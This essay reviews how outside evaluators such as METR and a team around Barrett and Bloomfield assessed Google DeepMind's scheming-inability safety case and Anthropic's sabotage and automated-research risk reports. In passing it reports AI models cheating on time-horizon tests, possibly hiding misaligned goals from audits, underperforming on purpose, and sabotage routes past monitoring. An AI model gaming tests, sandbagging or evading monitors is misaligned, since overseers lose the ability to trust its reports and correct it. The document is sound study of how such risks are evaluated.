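*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) questioned both the safety case's premise and its tests. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the intended main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The review is a first response, without the further rounds of questions and answers that a regulator might have with a developer.

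Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, made its own list of ways an AI inside the company could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against parts of the original. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as a check on the confirmation bias of people who write a case for their own system.

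The reviewers asked whether the tests represented the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and how far that supported a claim about deployment. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Their conclusion about situational awareness was likewise stronger for the tasks than for deployment.

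Barrett and colleagues used labels instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise calculation also would not have resolved the main disagreements, which were about what the tests measured.

The reviewers challenged the premise with examples from outside AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

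The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident, and Knight Capital's loss was too small to qualify. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have planned the same outcome without arousing suspicion. But they undermine the claim that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm, and Google DeepMind's estimate of the stealth required depends on that claim. According to Barrett and colleagues, the safety case supports it only with a short analogy with human employees.

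Other objections concern things that the safety case leaves undefined:

- It doesn't say how much harm counts as severe.
- It doesn't say whether the "AI model" includes the harness, memory and tools around it.
- It covers "internal deployment" without specifying whether that means a research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

An evaluator needs the last two details to judge whether a test resembles deployment.

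In their first counter-case, the reviewers draw on experience in other safety-critical industries to argue that tests of a black-box model (one whose inner workings the evaluator can't inspect) cannot on their own justify such a high-stakes deployment decision. Their conclusion is reasonable in this case, because the tests cover only a few situations and a clean record can't rule out rare failures. Behavioural tests may still be useful alongside other evidence, and the reviewers don't claim otherwise.

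The reviewers also called the main claim clear, the evaluations thoughtful and the decision to publish the tests commendable. They found the paper unusually open about its structure, its reliance on test results and some of its possible defeaters. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

Some of the criticism may also be harsh because Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as exploratory research. It lacks hazard logs and a full model of the company's oversight, which a research paper would not normally include. If the company relied on it for deployment, their absence is a serious gap.

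### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic's reports combine evaluations with several other kinds of evidence. In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Its three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning when working on them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Capability evaluations supported the first claim, and Anthropic's alignment assessment was important for the third.

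METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) agrees with the report's overall conclusion and the first of its three claims, and mostly agrees with the other two. One of its criticisms concerns trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR points out that these flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them gives little information about how often an audit would miss a rare or subtle flaw, which a reviewer needs to know to weigh an audit that finds no flaws.

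METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that METR had enough access to draw out the model's best performance and that nobody at the company had seen the model underperform on purpose. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Outsiders could not have discovered this possible pressure by running more tests. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which makes that reasoning less useful as evidence.

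Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) again agrees that the risk is "very low but not negligible". However, METR was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

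Anthropic had considered eight routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and this doubt affected only three. METR found its arguments about those three weaker because they relied on the alignment assessment, and rated its own position on them as "mostly agree". It fully agreed with Anthropic about the other five.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. It wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail, so that a test could prove the prediction wrong. Without such a prediction, a company can argue afterwards that almost any success falls short of the dangerous level.

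The review gives two examples of how a reviewer should treat imperfect data. METR found cheating in 19 runs in its time-horizon tests of Opus 4.6 and 5 in those of Opus 4.5, but warned that it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. Anthropic also told METR privately that its own experiments with one sabotage test had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

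METR wrote separate reviews of the drafts it received on 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic's changes between drafts resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the review of the earlier draft because that review assesses the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how much the review process improved the final argument.

### Why METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate

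In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development as "very low". Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
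| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | Scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 for ruling out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Anthropic reported that none thought the model met the threshold |
| Tracking of the pace of model improvement | Roughly steady progress, with low confidence |

The interactive evaluations had largely stopped supporting the argument. A score well below 0.6 on the research projects would have been evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher. It scored 0.613, so this test can no longer rule that ability out. The score doesn't show that the model has the ability either, since the projects are small and the test designer chose the 0.6 limit by judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey.

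METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains why the survey was too weak for that role. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1 percent, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 for distinguishing between those two groups.

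The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction said that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the dangerous capability level in or out, and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that staff can judge such questions accurately, partly because of its earlier experiment on how AI affects software developers' productivity.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, though these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even friendly questions can bias a result if only one side receives them,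 because someone who had answered "unlikely" by mistake would not have had the same chance to correct it.

One of the five participants never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR's original review (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR left the issue out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The two versions otherwise reach the same conclusion, and METR recommends reading the original.

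METR also found gaps in the reasoning. AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, for instance by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose the direction. A model could therefore be dangerous without fully replacing anyone. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, but did not argue in detail that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

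METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this largely on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report. A decision-maker in February would not have had those months of experience. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but gives little support to how Anthropic reached it.

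METR's agreement in these reviews should carry slightly less weight because Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the March and May reviews. If a company can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will tend to be favourable. This is less of a concern here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was carrying out the reviews, so people would have noticed if one never appeared, and because the published reviews contain substantial criticism. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

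### Later reports

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The test results did not change, but they supported a narrower claim than the report had first made.

METR has also begun to assess companies itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Studying several developers at once makes it easier to tell whether a weakness in the evidence is specific to one company or common across the industry.

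Anthropic published its second full Risk Report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Webull reports that Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February. By November, as described earlier, it was telling investors that it had met its automated research threshold.

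The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. thezvi's commentary is itself an informal review, made possible by the report's publication. One of its objections is to Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review.

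The objection also applies to METR's use of public experience with Opus 4.6. A lack of reported incidents is good evidence only if someone would probably have noticed and reported one. That seems likely for the full automation of a scientific field, but much less likely for a small act of sabotage in a large body of code.

### Proposals for making evidence easier to review

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed with Rushby. The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers check that the argument is logically valid, look for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and confirm that each has been resolved or its remaining risk assessed and accepted. The method also encourages developers to reuse well-tested "theories", general arguments for why a certain kind of evidence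 supports a certain kind of claim. Reviewers can quantify the strength of evidence with measures such as the likelihood ratio.

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case was only a modest test of quantifying confidence. The review team never calculated its confidence in the main claim, because doing so is most useful once an argument is valid and its defeaters are resolved. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the process made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". A single confidence figure for a whole safety case would therefore be premature.

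Numbers can still help reviewers locate a disagreement. If one reviewer thinks a dangerous model would fail the tests 15 percent of the time and another thinks 60 percent, they know which assumption to investigate. Tests on reference models known to have the ability, like those suggested earlier for attack campaigns, could then partly replace their guesses with measurements.

Anthropic's August report takes another approach. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the report formalises its argument about misalignment more than its arguments about automated research and weapons. As thezvi describes it, the model divides misalignment into three types: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but limited to certain contexts. Expected harm is then

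Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that type *i* occurs, *h*ᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and *u*ᵢ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

thezvi objects that this is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the terms. The formula is still useful for showing where evaluations contribute. Many varied tests can lower the estimated probability of pervasive misalignment, because it should appear in many of them. They do much less for the type limited to certain contexts, which by definition tests could plausibly miss. An evaluator who adds runs in the same scenarios is therefore mostly reducing a term that may already be small.

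A simpler measure would be the share of steps between the individual runs and the decision that an outside reviewer can repeat from the records. Google DeepMind's case would do well on the early steps because the tests, pass rules and results are public, so anyone can check that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two awareness tests. It would do badly on the final steps, where the link to a deployment decision is unclear. In Anthropic's survey, the follow-up conversations would be the weak step.

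An average score could hide the most important gap. If the survey had five steps and a reviewer could repeat four, it would score 80 percent, even though the missing step had changed how Anthropic counted five of the 16 answers. The reviewer should therefore list the missing steps alongside the score. The score also does not measure whether the tests were valid.

Safety engineers complain more broadly that AI developers start from test results when they should start from hazards. In aviation or car-making, a company first works out what could go wrong, how severe it would be and how much evidence that severity calls for. It then derives safety requirements and uses the safety case to show that it has met them. Barrett and colleagues found no such analysis published with Google DeepMind's paper. They also argue that testing the product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation,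 such as how it makes changes and handles mistakes.

Part of this advice would take little effort to follow and would directly improve how developers use interactive evaluations. A developer that first describes the deployed agent, including its tools, permissions and overseers, can design tests to match and can tell when a change makes old results obsolete. Other parts may transfer less well, because methods for quantifying failures work best when engineers know how components fail, and nobody yet understands large language models in that way.

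Time is also an obstacle. METR began its review of the automated research section on 6 March and completed both versions on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model to which the conclusions did not apply. Reviewers could save time by examining in advance the parts that stay the same between models, such as the survey questions, scoring rules and thresholds. METR could then have objected to the survey's lowest option, "below 50 percent", before anyone filled it in.
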